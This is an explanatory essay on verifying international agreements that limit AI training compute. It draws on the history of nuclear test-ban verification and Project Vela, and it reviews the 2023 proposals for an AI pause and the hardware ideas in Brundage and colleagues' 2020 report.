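# Verification of international AI agreements as a problem without an owner

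## What it means to verify an AI agreement, and what it means for the problem to have no owner

In arms control and AI governance, verification means the processes and tools that give one party to an agreement confidence that another is keeping the rules. Proposals for treaties on advanced AI depend on it. A government that limits its own AI projects while a rival secretly continues weakens itself and may reduce the danger very little, so few governments would sign without some way of checking. Much of the equipment for checking does not yet exist in working form, and for years hardly anyone had the job of producing it.

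The definition follows *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which adds that the confidence typically comes from detecting violations. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives verification three purposes: catching breaches, discouraging them by making would-be cheats expect to get caught, and letting honest parties show that they are honest. Punishing a breach is a separate job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the nuclear example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects and then refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council.

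The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought it unlikely that secret violations would seriously threaten them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, was delayed for decades until negotiators worked out how to verify compliance. Harack and colleagues, who draw this comparison, suspect that AI agreements will need robust verification, since a state that believes AI is strategically decisive won't tolerate much doubt about what its rival is doing.

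Research on verification usually describes two roles, which Baker and colleagues name using terms from computer security. The *prover* declares what it did and tries to show that the declaration is true, and the *verifier* checks it. The prover can be a company or a government, and the verifier can be a rival government or a third party. In a treaty between two rivals, each state plays both roles. Researchers don't assume the prover is honest. Harack and colleagues, for example, design for a state that wants to demonstrate compliance but is also looking for ways to cheat. The verifier can learn some things without the prover's help by using satellites and other intelligence, which diplomats call *national technical means*. But Harack and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot reliably show whether a state is following rules about AI. A satellite can photograph a data centre and its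 power lines, but not its software.

### A reference rule

*Compute* is the computing power of AI chips, specialised processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres. A *training run* is the computation that produces or improves a model by adjusting its *weights*, the long list of numbers that holds what the model has learned. The size of a run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, where one operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. (FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second.) *Inference* is running the finished model to get outputs. A training run takes far more compute than a single inference, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) attributes most AI compute to inference, because so many people use the models. A developer could therefore hide a secret training run among the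 larger volume of inference.

With these terms one can state a simple rule to test every proposal against:

*Two rival states agree that no training run above a set number of FLOP may take place undeclared.*

The rule permits large runs if the state reports them. Scher and Thiergart analyse a stricter goal, that no run on known compute should exceed the threshold. In both cases, the verifier's main worry is a large run that nobody reported. They use training compute as a proxy for risk because the field did not understand AI safety well enough to support a better standard, and they don't claim that compute is the best thing to limit.

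The choice of training threshold greatly affects what a verifier has to look for. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would prohibit training above a specific threshold, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day, then 1,000 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month, while 100,000 chips need more than nine months to reach 10^27. Depending on the threshold, the verifier could be looking for anything from a cluster that fits in a modest building to a huge industrial site (or many smaller ones working together).

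Domestic law already contains thresholds of this type. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) looks at the EU's AI Act, the since-revoked US Executive Order 14110 and the UK's voluntary arrangements, and finds that all three jurisdictions rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of confirming them. If two rivals adopted the reference rule on that basis, each would have to take the other's compliance on trust.

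### Why the usual thing to check is compute

AI systems are built from data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms take up almost no space and can be copied without removing the original, whereas chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists four properties that make chips attractive to regulators: large clusters are detectable, because they fill buildings and draw a lot of power; compute is excludable, meaning that users can be denied access to chips; it is quantifiable; and a small number of firms dominate key steps of the supply chain. Baker and colleagues object to accounting for electricity instead, because it has so many other uses that the accounting would intrude on much more of the economy.

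The 2024 paper's claim that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified" is somewhat doubtful. Counting chips is fairly easy, but verifying compliance with the reference rule requires establishing what the chips did last month, which is not easy.

Harack and colleagues put this difficulty at the centre of their report. They say the new problem in AI agreements, compared with older arms control, is making credible claims about rules that apply to computations. The verifier then has to check that computations follow those rules. This leaves out intentions, which no inspector can observe, and it suits the reference rule well, because the verifier only has to add up the operations in a run and compare the total with a number. The verifier doesn't have to judge whether the resulting model is dangerous.

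A state may keep the rule and still defeat its purpose, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. A fixed threshold therefore lets through steadily stronger models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues that a durable halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as compute. Baker and colleagues also doubt that anyone could hold a fixed line indefinitely. They see verification as a way of watching the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. This aim is more modest than prevention, but it still requires the reference rule, or something like it, to work.

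### Three questions for the verifier

Checking the reference rule comes down to three questions:

1. Does the verifier know of every large data centre?
2. Is the declared work the real work?
3. Can the prover show all this without exposing model weights or other secrets?

Baker and colleagues derive a similar breakdown by logic. If every declared use of large-scale compute complies, and there are no undeclared uses, then every use complies. A declaration can be false, or it can honestly describe something forbidden. Undeclared work can happen inside a known data centre or at a hidden one. Ruling out each of these possibilities is a subgoal, so there are four. The reference rule requires only that runs be declared, so there is almost no need to check for honestly declared but forbidden work. A treaty that limited what models can do would need that check. For this reason, MIRI's *Summary* (2026),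 a plain-language version of Scher and Thiergart's report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds the abilities of the trained systems to the list of things to know. Secrecy is not a separate subgoal because it constrains how the verifier may pursue all four.

A regime built this way is about as good as its worst part. Suppose a state has a 90 per cent chance of getting caught if it lies about declared work and a 20 per cent chance if it builds a hidden site. A rational cheat builds the hidden site, so the overall chance of detection is about 20 per cent, however much money goes into improving the 90. (Baker and colleagues note that this ignores a cheat who commits several small violations in different places.)

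**Finding every data centre** is difficult because a state can easily show that it has a data centre, but a tour of its territory cannot quite prove that it has no others. Verifiers in other fields start from declarations and then look for inconsistencies. In AI, the finite stock of chips also helps, because the more chips a verifier has accounted for, the fewer remain for a secret project. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factories rather than searching for suspicious buildings. Developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites, so a secret project might use fifty small data centres instead of one large one. A secret chip factory would make the chip count unreliable. Harack and colleagues point out that money and engineers committed to known production are not available for hidden production, but this is only partial reassurance.

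**Checking the declared work** is hard in a different way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford group behind Harack and colleagues' report, observes that an inspector standing next to a computer, without special tools, learns essentially nothing about what it is computing. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, gives examples of claims that a prover might have to back up, among them that a set of chips is doing only inference and no training. (Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification hardware.)

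One approach is bookkeeping. Let K be the number of operations that the known chips could have performed over some period, V the number whose use the verifier has confirmed, and T the threshold. An undeclared run on those chips can be no larger than K − V, so the verifier wants

K − V < T.

At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If T is 10^25, the verifier must account for roughly 97 per cent of that capacity, and if T is 10^24, for 99.7 per cent. A cheat could also spread the run over several periods, in which case the verifier would have to account for an even larger share. These margins are demanding for methods that rely on sampling and approximation, and Baker and colleagues warn that it may be hard to tell a small violation from statistical noise using such methods. This is one reason they confine their analysis to activity that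 takes thousands of chips several months.

**Keeping secrets** matters because the evidence that would settle the other questions is often what a state or company most wants to protect. A rival who copies a model's weights has the model itself, and a military may see even a list of data centre locations as a list of targets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. One of their cases is Saddam Hussein's Iraq, which obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because it feared that inspections would reveal how the regime protected itself.

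The verifier also has secrets to protect. A test of whether a model knows how to make a biological weapon may contain some of that knowledge, and a prover who has read the test in advance can train a model to pass it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a possible solution: both sides inspect a piece of code, which then runs on private data and releases only the result. Unlike a human inspector, the code can be designed to retain nothing. The UK's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated a version of this. Harack thinks the existing technology is probably good enough for ordinary commercial models, but would not count on it against a determined attack by the United States or China, the two states most people have in mind when they imagine the treaty.

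Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data centre computations are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they survey need years of research and development, but they stress that inspectors with physical access can often make up for missing technology by counting chips and installing cameras. The optimism in both reports depends on political will.

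### Unsolved, neglected, unowned, blocked

Someone who says that the world "can't verify" an AI treaty could mean any of four things, and people often run them together.

- The problem is *unsolved*: nobody has a method that works, or nobody has built and tested one.
- It is *neglected*: too few people and too little money go into it, given its importance.
- It is *unowned*: a plan depends on it, and no person or body is responsible for delivering it, even if some people study it.
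- It is *politically blocked*: a party whose consent is necessary refuses.

Smallpox shows that a problem can lack an owner even after its core technical part is solved. Ransohoff, in *There should be ‘general managers’ for more of the world’s important problems*, recounts that a vaccine had existed for about 170 years before eradication. The World Health Organization adopted the goal of eradication in 1959 but gave it no serious funding. In 1966 it hired the epidemiologist D. A. Henderson to run the programme. He changed the vaccination strategy when the original one failed, and the last natural case came in 1977. Biological weapons inspection is a different case because the great powers had limited interest in a verification protocol, and a talented manager alone would not have changed that.

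Ransohoff calls a problem "orphaned" when many people work on parts of it but nobody considers the whole outcome their responsibility. Cankaya applies the word to AI verification in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a post reporting on a workshop of about 40 people. Cankaya also complains that the field is tiny and short of funds. A problem can be both neglected and orphaned, but the two conditions call for different remedies. More grants would produce more research on, say, chip security and monitoring devices, but they wouldn't make anyone responsible for noticing that hidden data centres had become the weak point. A verification regime is about as good as its worst part, so good work on individual parts won't produce a working regime unless somebody is responsible for how the parts work together.

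Ransohoff looks for a person who feels accountable. That is hard to observe from outside, and a sense of duty doesn't get an inspector into a foreign data centre. A more checkable test of ownership has four parts:

1. A *mandate*: someone with the authority to do so has assigned the whole outcome, not a study of part of it.
2. A *budget* on the scale of the outcome.
3. A *deadline* by which a working system must exist.
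4. *Someone who answers for failure*: a named person or office that bears the consequences if the deadline passes and the system does not work.

For the reference rule, the outcome would be a system that lets each state detect a large undeclared run by the other without either learning the other's secrets. Smallpox eradication in 1959 fails the test for having an owner because of its budget, whether or not its mandate was adequate. Research groups often fail because they have no measurable outcome. In *Working on vs. Solving*, Gamick admits this about Convergent Research, whose staff work hard on bottlenecks in science without a measurable endpoint.

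The main technical reports on AI verification do not name an owner for the problem, and mostly don't try to. Baker and colleagues say that they examine verification protocols, not which organisations should carry them out. Harack and colleagues discuss what kind of institution might oversee a treaty, but they address their next steps to states, industry and "any institution", so those steps do not yet have an owner.

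Part of the difficulty is that verification involves two jobs. One is running inspections after a treaty enters into force, which is what people usually picture when they propose an atomic energy agency for AI. The other is developing the means of inspection beforehand, as governments once did for nuclear test bans. A treaty can create an inspectorate, but the inspectorate would need tools on its first day that take years to engineer, so that work cannot easily wait for the treaty.

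Verification may lack an owner partly because states don't want a treaty; if they did, they might find the staff and the money. Participants in the workshop that Cankaya describes could not agree on how far a battle-tested verification system would change leaders' minds, and some thought that governments currently favour acceleration for reasons that verification would not address. But Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with widening the options for arms control late in the Cold War and helping to make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. Appointing an owner only once governments want a treaty may also be too late, because a crisis might make them want one within months and the work is estimated to take several years.

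## How nuclear test-ban verification acquired an owner

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on nuclear weapons tests, when nobody could reliably recognise a small underground test. The US government gave that problem to a research agency with a large budget almost four years before any test-ban treaty existed, but the full ban stalled anyway. Writers on AI treaties often cite this history.

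### Telling a test from an earthquake

A test in the air or under water spreads sound waves and radioactive debris over long distances. A deeply buried test can keep its debris underground, leaving distant observers with only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the one method that scientists of the time accepted for telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave to reach each station should push the ground up. An earthquake pushes the ground up in some places and pulls it down in others, so a clear downward reading points to an earthquake. But background vibration can hide the faint first movement from a small event. If only a few stations get a clear reading and all show a push, the source could be an explosion or an earthquake whose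 downward readings were too faint to make out. A cheating host could also disguise an explosion by swapping a few wires in the instrument, so Western delegates refused to rely on stations run by the Soviets.

Experts from both sides had little evidence to work from when they met in Geneva in the summer of 1958. There had been only one fully contained underground test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). About ten earthquakes a day produce waves of similar size. American physicists estimated that identifying 90 per cent of events of one kiloton and above would take about 650 stations, while the Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. The experts settled on a British design with 160 to 170 posts on land, which was supposed to identify 90 per cent of events at five kilotons. Inspectors would have to deal with the events it could not identify,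 which the Soviets put at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

The agreement lasted a few months. In January 1959 American negotiators reported that new tests in Nevada had raised the 90 per cent threshold from five kilotons to about 20. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look the same as a five-kiloton explosion. According to Richards and Zavales, the number turned out to be approximately zero.

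Later that year the two sides' scientists disagreed along national lines about the same measurements, as Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, recounts. They fitted different formulas to the relation between an explosion's yield Y, in kilotons, and its seismic magnitude M (log is the base-10 logarithm):

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

At 20 kilotons the magnitudes given by the two formulas differ by only about 0.1, but at one kiloton the American formula gives 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, the Americans expected 25,000 earthquakes a year that could be confused with a one-kiloton test, and the Soviets expected 3,000. The Soviets had discarded readings from distances at which they thought stations were unreliable, while the Americans had kept all readings. Both choices had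 scientific arguments behind them, and each suited the government that had sent the scientists.

### The big hole

Meanwhile, physicists at RAND, a think tank that advised the US military, had found a way to cheat on a test ban. Edward Teller, a weapons physicist who opposed a ban, had suggested the question to them. If a bomb goes off inside a large enough cavity, the surrounding rock springs back instead of being crushed and passes on a much weaker wave. Albert Latter of RAND calculated that this *decoupling* could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton explosion, 20 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, could then look like one kiloton. Latter opposed the ban, but Hans Bethe, who supported it, also defended the theory in front of the Soviet delegation.

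Decoupling proved much harder to do than to calculate. A government panel under the scientist Lloyd Berkner estimated that it would likely weaken signals about tenfold. Experiments with chemical explosives supported the principle but gave a factor below 300. By 1965, the US government had spent more than the planned $3.2 million preparing a cavity for a decoupled shot of just 100 tons, but had not started building it. Yet in 1963 Romney still told Congress that decoupling could weaken signals by a factor of 200.

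A few physicists can propose a way to cheat within months, but ruling it out takes experiments. In this case the convincing experiments were nuclear explosions, which the three governments had suspended during the talks. In *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky*, James Killian, President Eisenhower's former science adviser, suggested disclosing the theory at Geneva and agreeing on tests of it, and doubted that any experiment without nuclear explosions would convince anyone. Anyone designing AI verification should expect the same asymmetry, since people will propose clever, untested ways to evade every method.

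The physicists were not to blame for everything that followed. The suspension of testing ended when the Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists technical doubt, domestic pressure and competition for world opinion among the problems in the talks.

### Three inspections or seven

An inspection under the proposed ban meant a visit to the site of an event that the seismic stations could not identify. In 1960 the United States wanted to inspect about 30 per cent of such events, by its reckoning 20 a year in the Soviet Union. It later lowered its demand to between eight and ten visits, and by February 1963 to seven. The Soviet Union offered three in 1960, withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying inspectors would be "NATO spies", and later offered two or three again, according to a chronology in TIME.

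Better data partly explain why the United States came to demand fewer inspections. Researchers found, for example, that the Soviet Union had about 170 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.0, not 600, so there were fewer suspicious events to visit. But neither the American demand for seven inspections a year nor the Soviet offer of three came from a calculation. An article on AI limits in War on the Rocks, a defence policy magazine, describes both numbers as political judgments about how much remaining uncertainty each government should accept.

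Wiesner's *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* shows how small the technical gap had become. He told President Kennedy that the talks had reached "a complete impasse", and pointed out that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. He thought three inspections anywhere plus two reserved for the Kuriles would deter cheating about as well as five anywhere. If the parties pooled the quota over five years, the United States could make up to seven inspections in one year while Khrushchev kept his three for the country as a whole.

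Wiesner admitted that he did not know whether the Soviets wanted a ban at all. Richards and Zavales doubt that the US Senate would have approved a comprehensive treaty even if the two sides had agreed on a number. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests, and the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It contains no verification provisions, because each side expected to detect prohibited tests with its own national technical means. Testing moved underground, where the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 tests over the next three decades, or about one a week.

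### Project Vela

The search for better detection began well before this. In March 1959 Berkner's panel recommended spending about $18 million a year on improving seismology, plus $12 million a year for two years on test explosions. American seismology had been receiving about $0.7 million a year in national support. On 2 September the Defense Department started a programme, soon named Vela, and gave the money to its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA). According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), Vela's aims were to detect smaller explosions, find reliable ways of identifying them, and develop techniques for on-site inspection.

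Vela spent $202 million (unadjusted for inflation) on seismology before 1970. From then until 1987, ARPA's annual budget for the work ranged from $8 million to $31 million, and the agency stayed involved until 1996. The money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standardised stations and for research which found that putting instruments in deep boreholes made signals five to ten times clearer against the background. Earthquake records from the network also helped geologists establish the theory of plate tectonics. A separate branch of Vela developed satellites to detect explosions in the atmosphere and in space.

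Vela clearly passes two of the four parts of the ownership test. ARPA had a mandate to produce a capability, not just a study, and Richards and Zavales report that the government spent what the panel had recommended. The founding aims included no deadline. ARPA was an identifiable office that Congress and the Pentagon could hold to account, but it is unclear what would have happened to anyone there if seismologists had failed.

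Vela was also one country's programme. It helped the United States watch the Soviet Union but did little to reassure Moscow, which worried that Vela's planned nuclear explosions would serve weapons research. The worry had some basis, since the Defense Department planned to attach weapons-effects experiments to the explosions. The department had its own reasons to pay for Vela, because it wanted to know about Soviet weapons with or without a treaty. In 1961 Kennedy created a separate agency for arms control as a whole, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The diplomat Goodby stresses that its purpose was to concentrate skilled people on the area indefinitely, rather than to appoint a "czar" for one issue.

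### From a national programme to a treaty network

Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the US government had wanted in 1963. They could do so even though nobody had built the network that the experts designed in 1958, which would have performed about ten times better than the 1963 requirement.

One remaining problem was that the same yield produces different signals in different rock. In 1960 American experts, using another formula, took magnitude 4.75 to mean about 20 kilotons. That magnitude later turned out to mean about 10 kilotons at the Nevada site and only 2.5 at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. Seismologists can correct the formula for a site if they have a yield measured there. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American scientists took their instruments to a Soviet nuclear test in Kazakhstan,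 and Soviet scientists took theirs to an American one in Nevada. The two governments wanted to settle how to check compliance with a treaty they had signed in 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The experiment let the prover and the verifier try out the tools together before relying on them, and the governments ratified the treaty in 1990.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 gave an international organisation the job of building a verification system and having it ready when the treaty took effect. The planned network has some 300 stations that detect waves in the ground, oceans and air and sample the air for radioactive particles. It grew partly out of Vela, since an ARPA-funded seismic centre became the prototype of its data centre. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, puts the verification budget at about $100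 million in 2020 and reports that the network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. The treaty has never entered into force, because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

### A scanner that measured very little

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. American inspectors used an X-ray machine called CargoScan to check that a Soviet factory was not shipping banned missiles. In the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says the machine showed the diameter of a missile inside a rail car but not the design details the Soviets wanted to protect. He credits CargoScan with making the treaty possible.

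The scanner plays a smaller role in Baker's account. Inspectors at the factory gates relied on looking, measuring lengths and weighing, and used X-rays "when necessary". American and Russian negotiators dropped permanent monitoring at factory gates from a later arms treaty, New START, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. The scanner is still a good model for a designer, because it checked what the treaty required and revealed little else. An equivalent device for the reference rule would confirm that a training run stayed below the threshold without exposing the weights or the training method.

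### Lessons for AI, and who does the inspecting

Mauricio Baker wrote the 2023 study mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, and later led the 2025 report by Baker and colleagues. In the 2023 study, he reviewed the verification of nuclear non-proliferation treaties, American–Soviet arms limits and test bans. In each group, the strongest widely used system had no known major failure. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because few states are known to have attempted serious violations of those systems, and a successfully hidden violation would not appear in the record.

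The weaker systems did fail. The original inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covered nuclear sites that states had declared, and they missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Some of Iraq's were in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. One of the negotiators' assumptions was that national intelligence agencies would find hidden sites and volunteer the information, but none was obliged to. The search for hidden sites therefore had no owner, although the rest of the regime did. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's programme, governments gave the IAEA wider powers to look for undeclared sites, though only in states that accept an additional agreement.

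Baker concludes that verifying rules on very large AI training runs would be about as hard as problems that nuclear negotiators solved, provided that somebody makes two preparations. The first is to develop affordable ways of checking chips without exposing secrets. The second is to set up a limited verification system early, with enough authority to expand it when governments are willing. Every strong nuclear system he studied grew out of a weaker one. His optimism depends heavily on the first preparation, which is roughly equivalent to Vela's work in seismology.

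*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) used records at Uppsala University to examine 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In 58 of the 61 mechanisms from two-party agreements, the parties inspected each other. International bodies mattered more in agreements among many states, and they handled 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, in which a verifier follows up a specific suspicion. If the United States and China signed the reference rule and followed the usual two-party pattern, they would use the resulting tools to inspect each other. Each would then need its own inspectors, equipment it trusted and a capable programme to provide them, whether or not an international consortium also developed shared tools.

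### Does technology make treaties possible?

Fist thinks technology enabled the great nuclear agreements, and some of the record supports him. ADST (2016), an oral-history archive of American diplomacy, recounts that the Western powers refused to accept a treaty without controls strict enough to verify it because they feared setting a bad precedent. The 1963 treaty covered every environment except the one that the two sides could not monitor from outside. Encouraging Vela results also gave American negotiators the confidence to offer new drafts in 1962.

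But adequate technology wasn't enough to produce a comprehensive ban. Seismologists met the American standard of 1963 within a few years, but governments didn't agree on a text until 1996. Verification also wasn't always necessary for an arms treaty. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed a nuclear arms treaty, SORT, with no verification methods of its own. US intelligence did not think it could confidently check Russian compliance once an older treaty's inspections ended, but it expected Russia to comply because large arsenals are expensive.

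Another Uppsala analysis also suggests a political explanation. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the same 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, yet the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, while the Open Skies treaty on observation flights scored 36. *Trust but Quantify* attributes such exceptions to the politics of each negotiation. The scores depend on weights the team chose, and both Uppsala analyses came out of a two-day research event, so the analyses are better as descriptions than as tests of what causes treaties.

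The test-ban history fits a more limited claim than Fist's. Better technology reduces the uncertainty a government has to accept and removes some of the arguments against a treaty, but it never eliminates the uncertainty. Politicians decide whether to live with what remains, and an owner that can build a seismograph network still can't guarantee a Senate majority. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both superpowers more willing to compromise, but the best seismic evidence arrived several years later. If Vela had started in 1954, Kennedy might have had a stronger case while he had a willing counterpart, although the opposition in the Senate makes this far from certain.

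### More assurance, fewer secrets

The War on the Rocks article argues that better instruments could worsen the tradeoff between transparency and security. Its test case is an American–Chinese agreement very close to the reference rule. A verifier who collects chip counts, outages and usage records to check a training total also learns how quickly the other state could mobilise its computing power. As software improves at spotting banned runs, it can also extract more secrets from the same records, including those collected years earlier. If the prover releases less to protect itself, uncertainty rises, and domestic opponents can use that uncertainty to demand more access.

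CargoScan shows that engineers can sometimes avoid this trade-off by giving the verifier the answer without revealing the secret. The article calls for the same property in AI monitoring, which it terms *filterability*, and for a way for the inspected side to confirm what the verifier collected and kept. It concedes that achieving this for AI chips against a determined state is still conjecture. AI is the harder case because a data centre's activity reflects almost everything its owner is doing, while a missile's diameter is a single number that has little to do with its internal design.

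The analogy with nuclear weapons fails in other ways too. An underground test unavoidably shakes the ground in other countries, and uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth. Baker knows of no equivalent for AI, where the verifier also has to check computations. Governments also negotiated over nuclear weapons after seeing what they did to cities, while some of the dangers of AI were still more speculative when he wrote. One difference favours verification of AI, since the chip supply chain is concentrated while uranium comes from many places.

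The largest difference may be strategic. Some nuclear agreements rested on rough parity, in which each side could destroy the other even if one gained a small advantage. A government that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has much less reason to let a rival watch it, however good the monitoring system is.

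## Early calls for AI treaties, and the first people to notice the missing step

In the months after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, several prominent groups called for international limits on AI. They assumed that someone could check compliance, but no government had publicly started an AI counterpart to Project Vela. Some researchers already knew about this gap and had been working on parts of the problem since 2019.

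### Checking in the proposals of 2023

The best-known call was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories, about 27,500 by early May, asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wrote that the pause should be "public and verifiable", but they didn't explain how to verify it or name anyone to work that out. They also wanted developers and policymakers to set up authorities that would track "large pools of computational capability", which is much of what a verifier would need. But that work was supposed to happen in parallel with the pause, so the tracking would not have been ready when the pause began.

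Nine days later, the institute answered common objections in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). It suggested that the pause could apply to training runs above some compute threshold, which is close to the reference rule, and conceded that its wider governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The pause could therefore have ended before anyone could verify it. The word "verification" appears twice in the document, once about an online test for telling people from bots and once about fake signatures on the letter. The institute cited scientists' halt to some genetic experiments in the 1970s as a precedent. That halt began as restraint within a scientific community, which is much easier to achieve than restraint between two rival states that each fear the other will get ahead.

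The institute was much more specific in *Policymaking in the Pause* (April 2023), which recommended that governments monitor compute use in data centres on their territory and regulate the chip supply chain so that "chip firmware can alert regulators to unauthorized large training runs" (firmware is the low-level software built into a device). The footnotes cite a 2022 proposal for government compute monitoring, written by a think tank and several Anthropic employees, and a detailed design by Yonadav Shavit of Harvard for limiting how and when developers train AI systems. So within three weeks of the letter, the institute was citing people who had worked on how to do this. But the recommendation doesn't specify who would write the firmware. It also mostly concerns what a government can learn about companies at home, and an American chip that alerts an American regulator gives China no assurance.

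OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, signed by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, followed in May 2023. They expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for AI systems far more capable than people. Any project above a threshold of capability or compute would come under an international authority that could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards". They thought tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" towards making this possible. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of what the agency might later require, and individual countries could follow. This plan leaves the first work on inspection to the companies the agency would inspect. Energy records, like chip counts, don't show what a data centre computed.

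The IAEA comparison is only partly reassuring, because the agency's early inspections missed undeclared sites. Baker notes in the agency's favour that the states concerned all abandoned their weapons programmes, or had them exposed, before they built a weapon. An AI project might leave less time for either, since a large training run can finish within months.

The three OpenAI executives also suggested limiting how fast the most advanced AI could improve each year. OpenAI had earlier talked about limiting the growth of compute, in a statement that the pause letter quotes with approval. A compute limit is much easier to verify, because a capability limit requires governments to agree on how to measure capability and then test every leading system. The executives' post argues against trying to stop superintelligence altogether, because that would take "something like a global surveillance regime".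 A limit on growth would need some of the same surveillance, since a state could break it with a secret project. The distinction is still partly defensible, because a limit on only the largest projects leaves relatively few places to look, whereas a permanent ban would have to cover smaller and smaller projects as costs fall.

OpenAI's post also suggests that major governments could merge many existing efforts into one project. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, citing Hogarth, 2023) describes a stricter version in which states hand advanced AI development to a joint institution and the same work becomes illegal everywhere else. Declared work would be easier to check, because each member could place its own staff inside the project, but undeclared work would be no easier to find. A state could join, take the shared results and continue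 in secret at home, so the other members would still need a way to find hidden data centres and to tell what ordinary commercial chips were being used for. OpenAI mentions a joint project only briefly and does not say there who would develop these methods.

Arms control specialists made the condition more explicit in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which argued that states could ban some military uses of AI if they could verify each other's compliance. It added that verification would be difficult for any capability based on software.

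### What Brundage and colleagues asked for in 2020

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) had raised the question of verification three years before these proposals. The report grew out of an April 2019 workshop and has 59 authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks. Amodo dates the start of the verification field to a paper published a month before GPT-3's release, almost certainly this one.

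Brundage and colleagues began with a domestic problem. AI companies had been publishing ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies followed them. The report therefore concentrates on *verifiable claims*, which are statements that could be false and that people can test with evidence. In one example that resembles the treaty problem, a developer wants to know whether its competitors are following good practice or cutting corners.

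The report makes ten recommendations. Four concern institutions: a task force on how to run and fund outside audits, exercises in which people attack a system to find its flaws, rewards for reporting bias and safety problems, and the sharing of information about accidents. The software recommendations are for records of how developers build and use a system, research into explaining what happens inside models, and tools for training on private data without exposing it.

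The hardware recommendations matter most for treaties. Brundage and colleagues wanted industry and academia to develop security features for AI chips. Ordinary processors already had *secure enclaves*, isolated areas that protect a program and its data from the rest of the computer. In one experiment, training a small image-recognition model in an enclave took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data instead of 12.3, and the model's final accuracy was 90.8 per cent instead of 92.4. Both losses were small, but researchers had not shown similar results on chips designed for AI, and each new chip design would need fresh investment. If a chip could also sign a statement about the software it was running (*attestation*), the two features might guarantee that a model never left a particular chip, which would help a prover who worries about inspectors stealing its weights.

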